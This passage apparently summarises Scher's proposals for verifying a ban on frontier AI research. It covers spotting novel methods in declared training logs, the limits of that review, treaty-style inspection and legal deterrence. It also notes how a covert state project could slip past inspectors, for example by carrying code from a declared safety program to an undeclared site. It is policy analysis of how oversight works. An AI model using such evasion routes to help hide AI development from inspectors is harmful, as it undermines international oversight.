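A covert group working on small clusters would eventually need large ones, and the largest are the easiest to find. Engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Scher proposes to catch the group when it moves to large clusters, by reviewing training on declared clusters for methods nobody has seen before. If a new method turned up in a declared safety job and the logs contained no experiments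 leading to it, inspectors would have good reason to ask where it came from. The review can't catch a method that the group both invents and uses in secret.

Automating research makes a covert project easier to hide. Today such a project needs scarce experts as well as chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people do work that matters at the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. Once agents can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, which a government could take from one of its own companies.

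States have tools for finding hidden sites. American and Soviet arms treaties, from the first missile limits onwards, let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. Scher also expects a legal ban to cut the effort going into forbidden research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. The threat of prison might deter a company or an academic, but not a government that had ordered the work itself.

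A declared safety program could even supply methods to the hidden one. If its alignment agents found a way to train models more cheaply, the method might fit in a few pages of code, which an employee could carry to an undeclared site on a memory stick. Inspectors at the declared site could check every job, match every hash and find only genuine safety research.
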